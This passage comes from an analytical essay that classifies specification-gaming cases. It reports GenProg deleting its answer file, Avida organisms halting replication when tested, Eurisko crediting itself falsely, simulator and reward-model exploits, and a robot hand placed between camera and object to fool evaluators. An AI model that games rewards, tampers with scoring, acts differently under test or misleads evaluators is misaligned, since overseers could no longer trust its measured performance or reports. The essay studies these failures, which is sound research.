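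Weimer's own slide gives GenProg's fix as "delete trusted-output.txt, output nothing", but Lehman and colleagues leave out "output nothing". The omitted words suggest a different kind of test. If the test passed any output when the file of correct answers was missing, a candidate could print anything, but if it treated the missing file as empty, only a candidate that printed nothing would pass. The table compares these two possible tests after the file has been deleted.

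| Candidate | Test passes anything if the answers are missing | Test treats missing answers as empty |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the deleting code, prints nothing | Pass | Pass |
| Contains the deleting code, prints something | Pass | Fail |
| Lacks the deleting code, prints nothing | Pass | Pass |
| Lacks the deleting code, prints something | Pass | Fail |

The deleting code doesn't affect the result in either column. Under Weimer's version, selection could favour silent programs over ones that print, but it still couldn't favour deletion unless someone put the file back. The candidate that deleted the file may have had a brief advantage over candidates scored before the deletion. Even so, it might not have produced offspring, because GenProg normally stops once a candidate passes every test.

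The deletion is therefore better evidence that random variation can produce tampering by chance than that selection can build it up. Restoring the file before testing each candidate could have changed this, because only candidates that deleted it would then have benefited, and selection would have spread the deleting code through the population.

Neither account identifies the program under repair or describes the code that deleted the file. Weimer places the case in GenProg's work on assembly code and binary programs. In the assembly method that Schulte and colleagues describe, mutation could rearrange instructions but not change their contents, so the original program may already have contained code for deleting files. A scrambled program might also have reached such code by accident. Schulte and colleagues ran candidates inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that protects the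 real one, because their mutations had no safety checks and could make a candidate execute arbitrary code. The virtual machine wouldn't have protected the correct answers if they were inside it too.

The many retellings also rest on few published sources. Lehman and colleagues cite the paper by Schulte and colleagues for the deletion, but it doesn't appear in that paper. For the sorting and sleeping programs they cite Weimer's talk, but its published abstract names no exploits and lists only a discussion of mistakes, if time allowed. The slides are the earliest of these sources to describe all three. Weimer, Forrest and Schulte are among Lehman's co-authors, so people who worked on the system backed the 2018 account, but it isn't independent confirmation.

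### Organisms that stopped copying themselves during a test

Ofria's programs, which researchers call digital organisms, copied themselves and competed with one another, so those that copied themselves faster became more common. This competition took the place of the usual fitness function. An organism could speed up by performing certain tasks, which the system rewarded by running its code faster.

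Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations when mutation rates are high. To separate this from the benefit of performing tasks, he tried to prevent any mutation from increasing an organism's replication rate. According to Lehman and colleagues, the system paused whenever a mutation occurred and measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment. The system eliminated mutants that replicated faster than their parents and let the rest stay in the population.

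Replication rates then stopped rising, as expected, but later began to climb again. Ofria discovered that he had been giving organisms the same inputs in every test, and that they had evolved to respond to those inputs by halting their replication. Because they appeared not to replicate in the test, the system let them stay in the main environment, where they replicated faster than their ancestors.

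Such a response could evolve in small steps. Suppose a mutation makes an organism stop replicating when it receives a particular number as input. If that number is rare in the main environment, the mutation barely slows the organism's replication there. Any later mutation that speeds up replication can then go undetected, because the organism doesn't replicate during the test. This is only one possible route, since Lehman and colleagues don't report the order in which the changes arose.

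Ofria's test gave a misleading result even though the organisms left it unchanged. It correctly registered that they weren't replicating at that moment, but it was wrong to conclude that they would replicate no faster than their parents elsewhere. An organism that stopped replicating in the test protected itself but not its competitors, unlike the candidate that deleted the answers, so selection could favour the behaviour directly.

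Ofria next made the test inputs vary in the same way as inputs in the main environment, so that organisms could no longer respond specifically to the test. This helped, but replication rates continued to rise. The organisms now performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time, using the random inputs to determine when.

Lehman and colleagues give the example of an organism that performs a task half the time. If 100 such mutants are tested, about 50 perform the task, replicate faster than their parents and are eliminated. The other 50 or so don't perform it during the test, so they appear to replicate no faster than their parents and return to the main environment. There they perform the task about half the time and, on average, replicate faster than organisms that never perform it.

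The test therefore costs this group half its members, but the cost may be paid only once. The system tested an organism when a mutation occurred, so exact copies of the survivors presumably escaped further tests. Let p be the chance that an organism performs the task on a given occasion, and let b be the proportional increase in copying when it does. Compared with an equally large group that never performs the task, its numbers after n rounds of copying would be

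relative numbers = (1 − p)(1 + pb)ⁿ

The first bracket is the share that passes the test, and the second is the average advantage in each later round. The table uses an invented task that doubles the rate of copying, so b = 1.

| Chance of performing the task | Share passing the test | Relative numbers after 2 rounds | Relative numbers after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
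| 0.25 | 75% | 1.17 | 2.29 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.13 | 3.80 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 0.77 | 4.10 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The test selected for inconsistency, because organisms that always perform the task never pass, while those that perform it half the time have overtaken the non-performers after two rounds. The measurement failed here in a more ordinary way, since the system treated one reading of a variable quantity as typical.

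Repeating the test would have helped but probably wouldn't have solved the problem. An organism that performs the task half the time has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of not performing it in any of ten tests, but one that performs it a tenth of the time has a 35 percent chance. Slower improvements could still have gone undetected.

Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. The system then measured organisms in the same place where their speed mattered.

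The account is first-hand, since Ofria ran the experiment and is one of Lehman's co-authors. It explains both the failures and the repairs but omits replication rates, the number of generations and the evolved code. It is good evidence that the behaviour occurred, but not enough to reconstruct how it evolved.

### Programs that crashed the game

Salge and colleagues reported in 2008 that computer players they were evolving for a strategy game had developed ways to crash it. Players that lost were more likely to be dropped from the population, and a crash could end the game before the system recorded a loss. Selection could therefore favour players that crashed games they were about to lose. This is best classed as measurement tampering, because the crash benefited the player by stopping the scoring process. The report is first-hand but brief.

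Another program won a student competition by crashing its opponents rather than the scoring. In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen's artificial intelligence class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. Most students wrote programs that searched through possible moves. One entry used an evolved neural network, whose outputs passed through an exponential function so that it could choose squares over a wide range of distances. This also let it choose squares absurdly far away.

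Lehman and colleagues report that evolution produced a strategy of playing a distant square right away, which won many games. The opposing programs enlarged their record of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match. Storing every square of a board a million squares wide and a million high would take a trillion entries, or about a terabyte of memory at one byte each.

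The opponents failed to finish their games, and the rules treated that as a loss, so the record of wins was accurate. If the opposing programs count as part of the game's world, this is a simulator exploit, because the evolved player benefited from a flaw in their code. It would have been tampering if the move had crashed the program that kept the score. The 2018 account is first-hand, because Miikkulainen is a co-author, but it describes a class held two decades earlier.

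### Eurisko's false credit and the reported timing attack

Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, used rules of thumb that could create and modify other rules. It gave each rule a value and credited rules that had helped to produce valuable ones. Lenat found that one rule had risen in value by inserting its own name as a creator of valuable rules that other rules had produced.

This is a fairly pure case of measurement tampering. The rule falsified the record from which Eurisko calculated credit, and this raised the rule's own value, so Eurisko's scoring could favour the behaviour directly. But Eurisko didn't rely only on random mutation and selection. Its rules guided the creation of new rules, which makes the case weaker evidence about selection without foresight. The story comes from Lenat's own first-hand account, and he is the only witness.

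The evidence is much weaker for an evolved image classifier that supposedly used a timing attack, inferring hidden information from how long a computer takes to do something. According to the story, images with different labels were stored in different places on a hard drive, and the classifier worked out the labels from differences in access time without examining the pictures. This is technically plausible, but the claim comes from a comment on an internet forum, and no published experiment supports it.

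Even if the story is true, it probably describes proxy gaming rather than tampering. The classifier would have given the correct labels, and the scoring code would have counted them correctly. The mistake would have been to treat correct labels as a sign that the program could recognise images.

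## When does exploiting a simulator's errors corrupt the measurement?

GenProg's candidates ran on the same computer as their tests and could reach the tests' files. A creature in a physics simulator usually has no such access, because it can only move its simulated body. But the simulator makes errors when it calculates the effects of those movements, and some of these errors raise the creature's score. Whether exploiting them corrupts the measurement depends largely on what the researchers are using the simulator to find out.

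### Where simulators go wrong

A physics simulator calculates motion in short jumps of time, or time steps. At each step it works out the forces on every object, then the object's new position and velocity. The simplest rule for doing this is the Euler method:

new position = x + hv

new velocity = v + ha

Here x is the position, v the velocity, a the acceleration and h the length of the step. The rule treats velocity and acceleration as constant during the step, although both change, and the resulting mistake is called an integration error.

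The error is small in slow movement but builds up in fast movement. For a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring, each Euler step multiplies the energy by 1 + ω²h², where ω is 2π divided by the time of one full bounce and h is the time step. The table shows this growth over ten simulated seconds with a step of 0.01 seconds. A perfect simulator would give 1 in every cell of the last two columns.

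| Time for one full bounce | Energy multiplied at each step by | Energy multiplied after 10 seconds by |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3 s | 1.0001 | 1.1 |
| 2.1 s | 1.0009 | 2.5 |
| 0.63 s | 1.01 | about 21,000 |

In work published in 1994, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved creatures made of jointed blocks, with their bodies and neural controllers evolving together. According to Lehman and colleagues, his simulator first used the Euler method, and some of the creatures bred for swimming speed evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly. The accumulated errors gave them free energy, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The simulator Sims eventually published used a method that adjusts its step size according to its estimated error, which removes most of the benefit of twitching.

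Collisions are a second source of free energy. Because objects move in jumps, a ball that is just above the floor at one step may be partly inside it at the next. The simulator has to detect the overlap and push the two apart, often with a force that grows with the depth of the overlap, as if it had compressed a spring. A real spring stores only the energy that something spent compressing it. A simulated one can appear already compressed, because the ball skipped the moments in which it would have done that work. If the spring has stiffness k and the overlap has depth d, the ball gains up to

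½kd²

and d can be as large as the ball's speed multiplied by the time step. A step ten times as long can therefore create a hundred times as much energy.

Sims's jumping creatures exploited a flaw of this general kind. When a creature knocked the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way, an error in the collision code threw it into the air.

*Unshackling Evolution* (Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues, 2013) describes soft robots made of small cubes, up to 1,000 in the standard set-up. Some cubes swell and shrink rhythmically like muscle, while others are passive and either soft or stiff. Fitness was the distance the robot's centre of mass moved during ten cycles of swelling and shrinking. To save computing time, the simulator estimated how long a time step it could use for each robot. It treated robots with few cubes as more stable and gave them longer steps.

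Lehman and colleagues report that evolution exploited this shortcut as follows:

1. The robots evolved bodies of only a few cubes, so the simulator gave them a long time step.
2. Their lowest cubes sank into the ground between steps, before the simulator could detect a collision.
3. The simulator corrected the overlap by pushing the cubes upward.
4. The repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

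The researchers responded by raising the minimum body size, changing how the simulator chose the time step, and adding damping where a robot touched the ground. The later robots in Cheney and colleagues' paper mostly inch, jump or push themselves along. One type, the Jitter, moves by bouncing the back of its body up and down. Its long body and large share of muscle suggest that it moves under its own power. Rerunning the robot with a shorter time step could probably rule out help from errors in the simulated ground contact, which a video alone couldn't do.

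A third kind of error comes from the way computers store numbers. A 16-bit whole number can go up to 65,535, and adding 1 returns it to 0. This is called overflow, and it can make a very large quantity register as a very small one.

### Was the fast swimmer really fast?

One can argue that the program measured the creature's speed correctly. The creature swam only in simulated water, and it crossed that water at the speed the program recorded. Someone timing the animation with a stopwatch would have got the same figure. On this reading, the error is in the simulated world rather than the score, so the case is a simulator exploit.

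Now suppose an engineer wants to build a swimming robot. Testing thousands of candidates in a tank would take far too long, so she tests them in a simulator and builds only the winner. She uses the simulator's output to estimate how fast each robot would swim in real water. Under this interpretation, the simulator is the measuring instrument and the twitching swimmer's speed is a false reading, so the case is best described as a misled instrument.

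Engineers who work with soft robots already treat their simulators somewhat like instruments that need calibrating, such as pressure gauges. Lipson notes that even correct simulations are hard to match to reality, because many coefficients, including those for friction and damping, need calibrating by experiment.

A useful test is whether a candidate would still earn its score if someone built it. The twitching swimmer would fail this test. When Sims first bred creatures for speed on land, they evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, and some added a somersault to travel farther. These creatures would pass, since a real tower of blocks also picks up speed as it falls. This is proxy gaming on either reading, because the physics was right and the error was counting a fall as locomotion. Sims fixed it by letting each creature collapse and settle before scoring began.

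Lehman and colleagues report that an evolved system of lenses outperformed earlier designs by a factor of two. It met every formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. This too is proxy gaming by the same test, because such a lens would presumably focus light as calculated if anyone could make it.

Sims's purpose is a reason to call the twitching swimmers a simulator exploit, since he was making creatures for virtual worlds and left buildable robots to future work. Yet in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, a page about the project, he describes a set of outtakes as showing "unexpected methods of cheating". Breeding for speed alone doesn't forbid twitching, so he must have been holding the creatures to another standard, presumably the laws of motion his program was supposed to follow.

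A physics simulator calculates what certain equations imply, and it can get the answer wrong whether or not anyone plans to build a machine. Halving the time step and running the same swimmer again would show whether its speed came from the equations or from errors in solving them. By this standard, Sims's swimmers did produce a false reading. The argument is sound, but it would count almost any bug in a physics program as a measurement error. "Simulator exploit" is still the clearer term when nobody uses the score to predict anything outside the simulation.

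Cheney and colleagues' vibrating robots are harder to classify. The paper mainly compares how robots evolve under different conditions, such as body encodings, penalties and numbers of materials, and simulated distance is what matters for that comparison. But the paper also shows a soft robot from earlier work that researchers had evolved in simulation and then built, as evidence that such designs can exist physically. Insofar as the simulator was meant to find buildable robots, the distances it gave for the vibrating ones were misleading.

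The robots also come closer to tampering than Sims's swimmers do. By shedding cubes, they got the simulator to use a longer time step. If the simulator counts as an instrument, they changed one of its settings, and their scores rose as a result. But the designers had built in the rule that lengthened the step, much as some voltmeters are built to switch range automatically when the voltage changes. Triggering such a rule is better described as giving the instrument a misleading input than as tampering with it.

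This approach makes the classification depend on the simulation's purpose, so the same creature exploiting the same bug could count as corrupting the measurement in one laboratory and not in another. That is less troubling than classifying cases by their repairs, because researchers usually settle what a simulation is for before they run it, and their papers often record it.

A simulator's error is exploited when a score rises because of it, as happened when the swimmers twitched. Every simulator is slightly wrong, so small errors affect every score from a simulated robot, but that alone doesn't make every score corrupt. An error that slows all candidates by 2 percent, for example, makes the readings inaccurate but gives evolution nothing to exploit.

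### An aircraft brake, carbon atoms and a model of Doom

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the pressure on the drums to slow the aircraft smoothly. Lehman and colleagues report that Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He couldn't find a bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator.

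The flaw was in how the simulator calculated force when the hook caught the cable. Some of the evolved programs created a force so large that the number overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. Zero force meant no stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, which earned a perfect score.

The simulator stood in for real aircraft, so this was a false reading from an instrument. It may also have been false within the simulation. Stopping an aircraft of mass m, travelling at speed v, over a distance d takes an average force of

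F = mv²/2d

Stopping a 20-tonne aircraft within 90 metres from a landing speed of 60 metres per second takes an average braking force of 400,000 newtons. If Feldt's simulated aircraft stopped, a large force acted on them in the simulation while the score recorded zero force. Lehman and colleagues say that the solutions braked the aircraft very efficiently, but they don't say whether the program also used the zero to calculate the aircraft's motion.

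The type of overflow isn't entirely clear either. In their heading, they call it floating-point overflow, but in modern standard floating-point arithmetic a number that grows too large becomes infinity. Rolling over to zero is typical of integers.

William Punch's carbon experiment is a simpler case, because nobody was interested in simulated carbon for its own sake. He and a group of physicists were searching for a new low-energy structure similar to a buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon atoms. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The fitness function rewarded low energy, and evolution placed all the atoms at the same point.

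Real atoms repel each other strongly at very short distances. A model tested only on realistic arrangements may still give a nonsensical energy for an impossible one, and an evolutionary search will try impossible arrangements unless something prevents it. The low energy for overlapping atoms was therefore a false reading. The physicists changed the model to rule out such overlaps, but the next run found another low-energy arrangement that broke a different physical law, and they then ended the collaboration.

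Lehman and colleagues classify the carbon-atom case as a misspecified fitness function and the aircraft-brake case as an exploited bug. In both cases, a physical model gave a wrong answer about the real world, so they fall in the same category if we treat the model as a measuring instrument.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained neural networks to simulate the video game Doom from experience. As Dharna and colleagues explain, one network compressed each frame into a short code, and another learned to predict how the codes would change. Together the networks formed a "world model", a rough copy of the game. Ha and Schmidhuber then trained a small controller entirely inside this copy, using an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES.

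In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing. It could even make a fireball disappear as it was forming. These movements have no such effect in the real game. The researchers warned that such a policy looks good inside the model but fails in the actual game, usually because it leads to situations unlike those the model learned from.

The world model was a substitute for the game, so a high score inside it was a prediction of a high score in the game, and the prediction was wrong. The controller misled the instrument but did not tamper with it, because it never altered the prediction network's learned connections, which determine the network's predictions. The exploit could look like tampering because the controller received the network's internal state as input and, in the researchers' words, could "directly manipulate the hidden states of the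 game engine". But every action in the model changes those states, whether or not it exploits an error, just as stepping on a scale moves its spring.

Planners can exploit learned models too. A planner uses a model to predict the results of many possible action sequences, then carries out the one with the best predicted result. *Specification Gaming Examples*, the list that Krakovna and colleagues draw on, cites a 2017 paper by Mishra and colleagues for the observation that such planners tend to choose plans that pass through the parts of the environment the model represents worst.

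Choosing the plan with the highest of many uncertain predictions is enough to make its predicted score too high on average. Suppose that every plan is equally good and that the model's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the top prediction will be about 15 points too high among 10 plans and about 32 points too high among 1,000. Considering more plans therefore makes the prediction for the chosen plan less accurate, even though the model hasn't changed.

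Planners look ahead, so they are weaker evidence about selection without foresight than Ha and Schmidhuber's evolved controller is. Similar failures occur when a network learns to model the reward instead of the world.

### When the game is the whole world

A bug in a video game is different because the game usually isn't meant to predict how a real machine behaves. Researchers at the University of Freiburg used an evolutionary algorithm to play Q\*bert, an Atari game in which the player hops between platforms, and the algorithm exploited two bugs.

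In the first, the agent lured an enemy into jumping off the platforms with it and collected the points for the kill. Lehman and colleagues report that the game didn't count this as losing a life, so the agent could repeat it until the time limit. *Specification Gaming Examples* instead says that each kill earned enough points for an extra life, which would also let the agent continue indefinitely.

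The second bug was new to the researchers. After the agent completed the first level in a particular sequence, the game did not advance to the next. The platforms blinked, and the agent gained points rapidly as it moved. The best published score rose from around 24,000 to nearly a million.

The game's counter went up only to 99,999 and rolled over many times, so the final display would have shown less than 100,000. The reported total must therefore have come from adding up points as the agent earned them. The same kind of overflow gave Feldt's programs a perfect score, but here it would have lowered any score read from the display.

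Q\*bert's rules exist only as code, so the agent really earned the points, and the case is a simulator exploit. The score is less useful for comparing learning algorithms, since the difference between 24,000 and a million is almost no evidence of how well each one plays the rest of the game. That weakness comes from using points as a benchmark, since the points themselves were counted correctly.

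The StarCraft II agents exploited a different kind of flaw, in the software that connected them to the game. They ran out of their zone of control, and the software handed their troops to the game's built-in program without stopping the reward. The game and its built-in program both worked as intended.

Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the rewards were rising and the team thought training was going to plan. The team discovered the handover only when they looked at the agents' behavior. The rewards accurately recorded battles won, but the team had taken them as evidence that the agents were learning to fight.

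This is another simulator exploit if the connecting software counts as part of the simulated world. The researchers fixed the problem by preventing the built-in program from intervening, so leaving the zone no longer brought in a competent substitute.

### What happened after the repairs

Some repairs led directly to another exploit. Krčah (2008), in *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots*, set his work in the context of designing physical robots. He bred simulated creatures to jump, and according to Lehman and colleagues, his first fitness function was the greatest height the creature's centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but some produced motionless towers, whose centre of gravity was high from the start.

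Krčah then rewarded creatures for the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. Towers now scored nothing for standing still, but some tall creatures appeared to jump nearly ten times as high. Each was a long pole with a few large blocks on top. They kicked off and toppled head first, which swung the foot of the pole into the air.

The table compares the two definitions with a third. The jumper's size is from Lehman and colleagues, and the other two creatures are invented examples, each one metre tall.

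| Creature | Greatest height of centre of gravity | Greatest height of the block that started lowest | Greatest height of whichever block is lowest at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumper | about 15 cm | 7 cm | 7 cm |
| Motionless tower | 50 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| Toppling pole | about 80 cm | up to 100 cm | close to 0 cm |

The third definition requires the whole creature to leave the ground, which is what people normally mean by a jump. Sims had described much the same measure for his own jumpers 14 years earlier. But that measure would not have stopped his self-colliding creatures, because they did leave the simulated ground. Both of Krčah's exploits are proxy gaming, even though the simulator was standing in for real robots. Neither depended on a bug, since a real pole would topple in the same way.

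In the hide-and-seek experiment, the researchers added walls and a penalty to stop the hiders from running away forever. Accounts differ on how common the behaviour had been. Dharna and colleagues say it meant the hiders always won, while the researchers, quoted in *Specification Gaming Examples*, say it appeared "in rare cases". The changes seem to have worked, and the agents went on to build shelters and use ramps, as the researchers had hoped.

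They also found more flaws in the physics:

- Seekers climbed onto boxes and "surfed" them to the hiders' shelter. The agents moved by applying a force to themselves, and the simulator allowed this even when they weren't standing on the ground.
- Seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at a particular angle and launched themselves into the air.
- Hiders pushed ramps into the corner of the play area at an angle that forced them through the wall, where the seekers couldn't use them.

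The last exploit depended on walls that the researchers had added as a repair. The scores were accurate despite these simulator exploits, because the seekers who surfed on a box did reach the hiders, and the ramps were out of play. The researchers were studying how strategies develop through competition and had no plans to build a physical version of the playground.

Agents trained in StarCraft II also gamed a proxy, this time through the reward. To help the agents learn, the researchers rewarded them for any damage to an enemy's health or shields. Protoss enemies have shields that recover over time, and the agents learned to damage the shields, let them recover and damage them again instead of killing the enemy.

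Suppose an enemy has 100 points of health and 50 of shields, and each point of damage earns one point of reward. Killing it directly earns 150. Letting the shields recover fully n times first earns

150 + 50n

so the best strategy is to delay the kill for as long as possible. Subtracting a point of reward for every point of shield that recovers would bring the total back to 150 for any n. Dharna and colleagues say that the researchers fixed the problem but not how they did it.

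They also present the escape from the zone of control as coming after this repair, which would make it another case of one exploit replacing another. Foerster's account makes that doubtful. He places the escape in the first experiments that trained agents without a shaping reward, whereas the shield exploit depended on a shaping reward. The two exploits may therefore have come from separate experiments with different rewards, so fixing the first may not have led to the second.

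## How have learning agents misled sensors, reward models and human judges?

The StarCraft II agents earned accurate rewards, but the researchers drew the wrong conclusion from them. In other experiments, an agent's behaviour produced an incorrect evaluation from a sensor, a trained network or a person, and the learning algorithm reinforced that behaviour.

### A sensor that stayed on and a robot with no rear bumpers

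In *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (2019), Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues tested a reinforcement-learning agent called R2D3 on eight tasks in a simulated 3D world. In one task, Wall Sensor Stack, the agent earns its reward by collecting an apple in the next room. The door stays open only while a block touches a sensor on the wall. The intended solution is to stack two blocks so that one rests against the sensor, then walk through the door.

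Three people recorded 100 demonstrations of the task, and all three stacked the blocks. R2D3 learned from these demonstrations and its own attempts, but instead of stacking the blocks, it pressed one against the sensor in a precise way that triggered a bug. The bug kept the sensor active when the block was no longer touching it.

The demonstrations didn't contain the trick, but they probably helped the agent find it. A version trained without demonstrations never earned a positive reward on any of the eight tasks, in at least 10 billion steps of training on each. On two of the other tasks, Gulcehre and colleagues found that demonstrations drew R2D3 towards the relevant objects long before it could solve the task. An agent that keeps carrying blocks to a sensor has many chances to press one at the right angle by accident.

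The final reward was accurate, because the agent did collect the apple. The false reading came earlier, when the sensor kept registering contact after it had ended. This could also be called a simulator exploit, since the sensor and its bug were both part of the game code, but "misled instrument" is more specific because the sensor was meant to check that a block was resting against it. The case also borders on tampering, since the agent left the sensor in a false state. But any touch changes a contact sensor's state, and the fault was that this one failed to change back.

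*Specification Gaming Examples* lists a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner connected it to a neural network, rewarded it for speed and penalised it for hitting its bumper sensors. The robot learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers at the back. The only source for this case is a short social-media post.

The bumpers gave no false reading, since nothing was hitting the front of the robot. But they could not detect collisions elsewhere, and the reward treated no signal from them as evidence that the robot was hitting nothing at all. This is closest to proxy gaming. Testing the bumpers individually would have revealed no fault, whereas pressing a block against R2D3's wall sensor at many angles might have exposed the bug.

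Code that checks for success can also give false readings, as in one case described by Dharna and colleagues. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play the building game Minecraft and rewarded it for obtaining certain items. If a player clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory although the player hasn't made it. The reward code counted these phantom items. The agent learned to produce a phantom crafting table, which it couldn't use to make a pickaxe, so it never progressed to better tools.

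In a 2024 paper by Klissarov and colleagues, the second agent played the dungeon game NetHack and had to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. It passed the success check in 40 percent of attempts without leaving the first level. It found a yellow mold, killed it and ate it, which made the agent's character hallucinate. Every monster on the screen then changed its appearance at random each turn. The check tested only whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent, so it counted a hallucinated Oracle as the real one.

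The agent only had to wait. If one monster stood beside it and took on one of 400 appearances at random each turn, the monster would have about a 92 percent chance of looking like the Oracle at least once in 1,000 turns.

In both games the reward code was unchanged but received a false sign of success, so both are cases of a misled instrument. Earlier learning methods hadn't found the NetHack exploit. The researchers suggested that their method found it because it explored better, helped by a reward based on a language model's judgements of what looks like progress.

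### Why a learned judge fails under optimisation

A programmer can easily check whether an item is in a list. Checking whether a book is on a shelf is much harder when the robot has only a camera. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, describe a common alternative, the goal classifier. A user collects images of successes and failures, and a neural network learns to tell them apart. The robot's reward in state s is then

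r(s) = log p(success | s)

where p is the network's estimate of the probability that s is a success. An estimate of 0.01 earns −4.6, an estimate of 0.5 earns −0.7 and certainty earns 0. The estimate often rises smoothly as the robot approaches the goal, which helps the robot to learn.

*Specification Gaming Examples* credits Singh with a case in which a robot arm moved into a peculiar position and an image classifier gave a success probability of 1.0, although the arm had not done its task. The training images of failures presumably included nothing like that position.

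Training determines a classifier's output only for images that resemble its training examples. For other images, the output depends on how the network extrapolates, and some of its estimates will be far too high. A robot moving at random might almost never reach a state that the classifier overrates, but reinforcement learning steers the robot towards whatever the classifier rates most highly, whether or not the rating is correct.

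High test accuracy is therefore little protection. Suppose a classifier judges 10,000 images from a randomly moving robot and makes one mistake, accepting an odd arm position as a success, so its accuracy is 99.99 percent. If that position is easier to reach than the real goal, the trained robot may end up there in almost every attempt, and the same classifier will then be wrong almost every time. Wrongly rejected states don't become more frequent in this way, because they earn little reward and training doesn't steer the robot back to them.

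It is rarely practical to solve this by supplying examples of every kind of failure. VICE, a method Fu and colleagues published in 2018, instead collects failures from the robot's own behaviour. It treats the states the policy visits as negative examples and keeps retraining the classifier to separate them from the user's images of success. *SERL* (2024), a paper on software for training robots, compares this to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fakes and another learns to detect them.

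This may seem to punish real successes as well, since the policy will visit those too. In a simple version with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the best estimate the classifier can give is

p(s) = g(s) / (g(s) + q(s))

where g(s) is how often state s appears in the user's images and q(s) is how often the policy visits it. For the peculiar arm position, g is 0, so the estimate falls to 0 once the policy starts going there. For a real success that is equally common in both sets, the estimate is one half. Real successes therefore still earn more than false ones, provided that the user's images cover them well. Singh and colleagues report that VICE usually needs around 50,000 such images when it works from pictures.

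Their own method needs far fewer. At regular intervals, the robot shows the user one of the states it has reached since the last question, the one the classifier rated most likely to be a success, and the user says whether it is. A training run on a real robot took only 25 to 75 questions. Asking about the states the classifier was least certain of worked less well. The robot exploits states that the classifier confidently accepts, so questions about uncertain states can miss them.

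### Frozen reward models in Atari games

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained another kind of learned judge, a reward model. A person watches two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one. The reward model is a neural network that assigns a reward to each moment. If R₁ and R₂ are its totals for the two clips, it predicts that

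P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If two clips have equal total predicted rewards, the person is predicted to prefer either one with a probability of 50 percent. A lead of 2 raises the probability for the higher-scoring clip to 88 percent. Training adjusts the network to fit these probabilities to the person's choices. Meanwhile, the agent learns from the predicted rewards, and the person compares new clips as the agent's behaviour changes.

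Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, applied a version of this method to nine games. In most of their experiments, a program replaced the human judge and chose whichever clip had earned more points. The researchers blacked out the on-screen score so that the reward model couldn't read it, but they could still use the real score to check the model's predictions.

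Researchers tested the reward models by freezing the one from each game's most successful run and training a new agent on it from scratch. None of the new agents did significantly better than agents whose reward model had kept learning, even though a finished reward model should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse, and the predicted reward rose dramatically while the true score fell.

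The reward models were frozen, so the agents must have misled them rather than altered them. The models had probably generalised badly to situations that were rare or absent in their training clips. Human misjudgement can't explain the failure if, as seems likely, the models came from runs that used programmed comparisons.

Each of these reward models had already trained one agent to a good score. A second agent, starting from scratch, could reach situations that the first had never visited and that nobody had labelled. So a reward model's success with one agent is weak evidence that it will work with another.

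Continued feedback limits the damage because an exploit soon appears in the clips, where the person or program can rate it lower. Ibarz and colleagues still saw temporary exploits with continued feedback, especially when some labels were wrong, but they found lasting ones only when the reward model was frozen. Christiano and colleagues had seen something similar when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, some of their agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same shots in the same order.

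### The hand in front of the camera

More feedback helps only if the person giving it can see what happened. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post announcing the work of Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. Evaluators watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that came closer to a grasp. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object, and the evaluators couldn't see that it wasn't.

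The illusion depended on a single camera view. A simple camera puts a point that lies X to the side and Z in front of it at the image position

u = fX/Z

where f is a constant of the lens. A fingertip 4 centimetres to the side at a distance of 80 centimetres appears in the same place as part of an object 5 centimetres to the side at a distance of 1 metre. The 20-centimetre gap between them disappears from the image. The nearer hand does look larger, by 25 percent in this example, but that is hard to notice in a clip lasting a second or two without something to compare it with.

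The comparisons could have reinforced this behaviour in the following way:

1. The untrained hand moved at random. In some clips it was far from the object on the screen, and in others it overlapped the object.
2. Evaluators preferred the overlapping clips, which looked more like grasping.
3. The reward model learned to assign higher rewards to the hand positions in those clips.
4. The learning algorithm made those positions more common, so later comparisons often showed one overlapping hand against another.
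5. Evaluators couldn't distinguish a real grasp from a hand in front of the object, so the reward model learned to value them about equally.

An agent that receives equal rewards for two behaviours tends to settle on the easier one. The table uses invented success rates and assumes that the reward model gives 1 for anything the evaluators accept as a grasp. It also assumes that, with depth cues, they accept only 5 percent of the clips in which the hand merely blocks the view.

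| Behaviour | Attempts that succeed | Average reward without depth cues | Average reward with depth cues |
|---|---|---|---|
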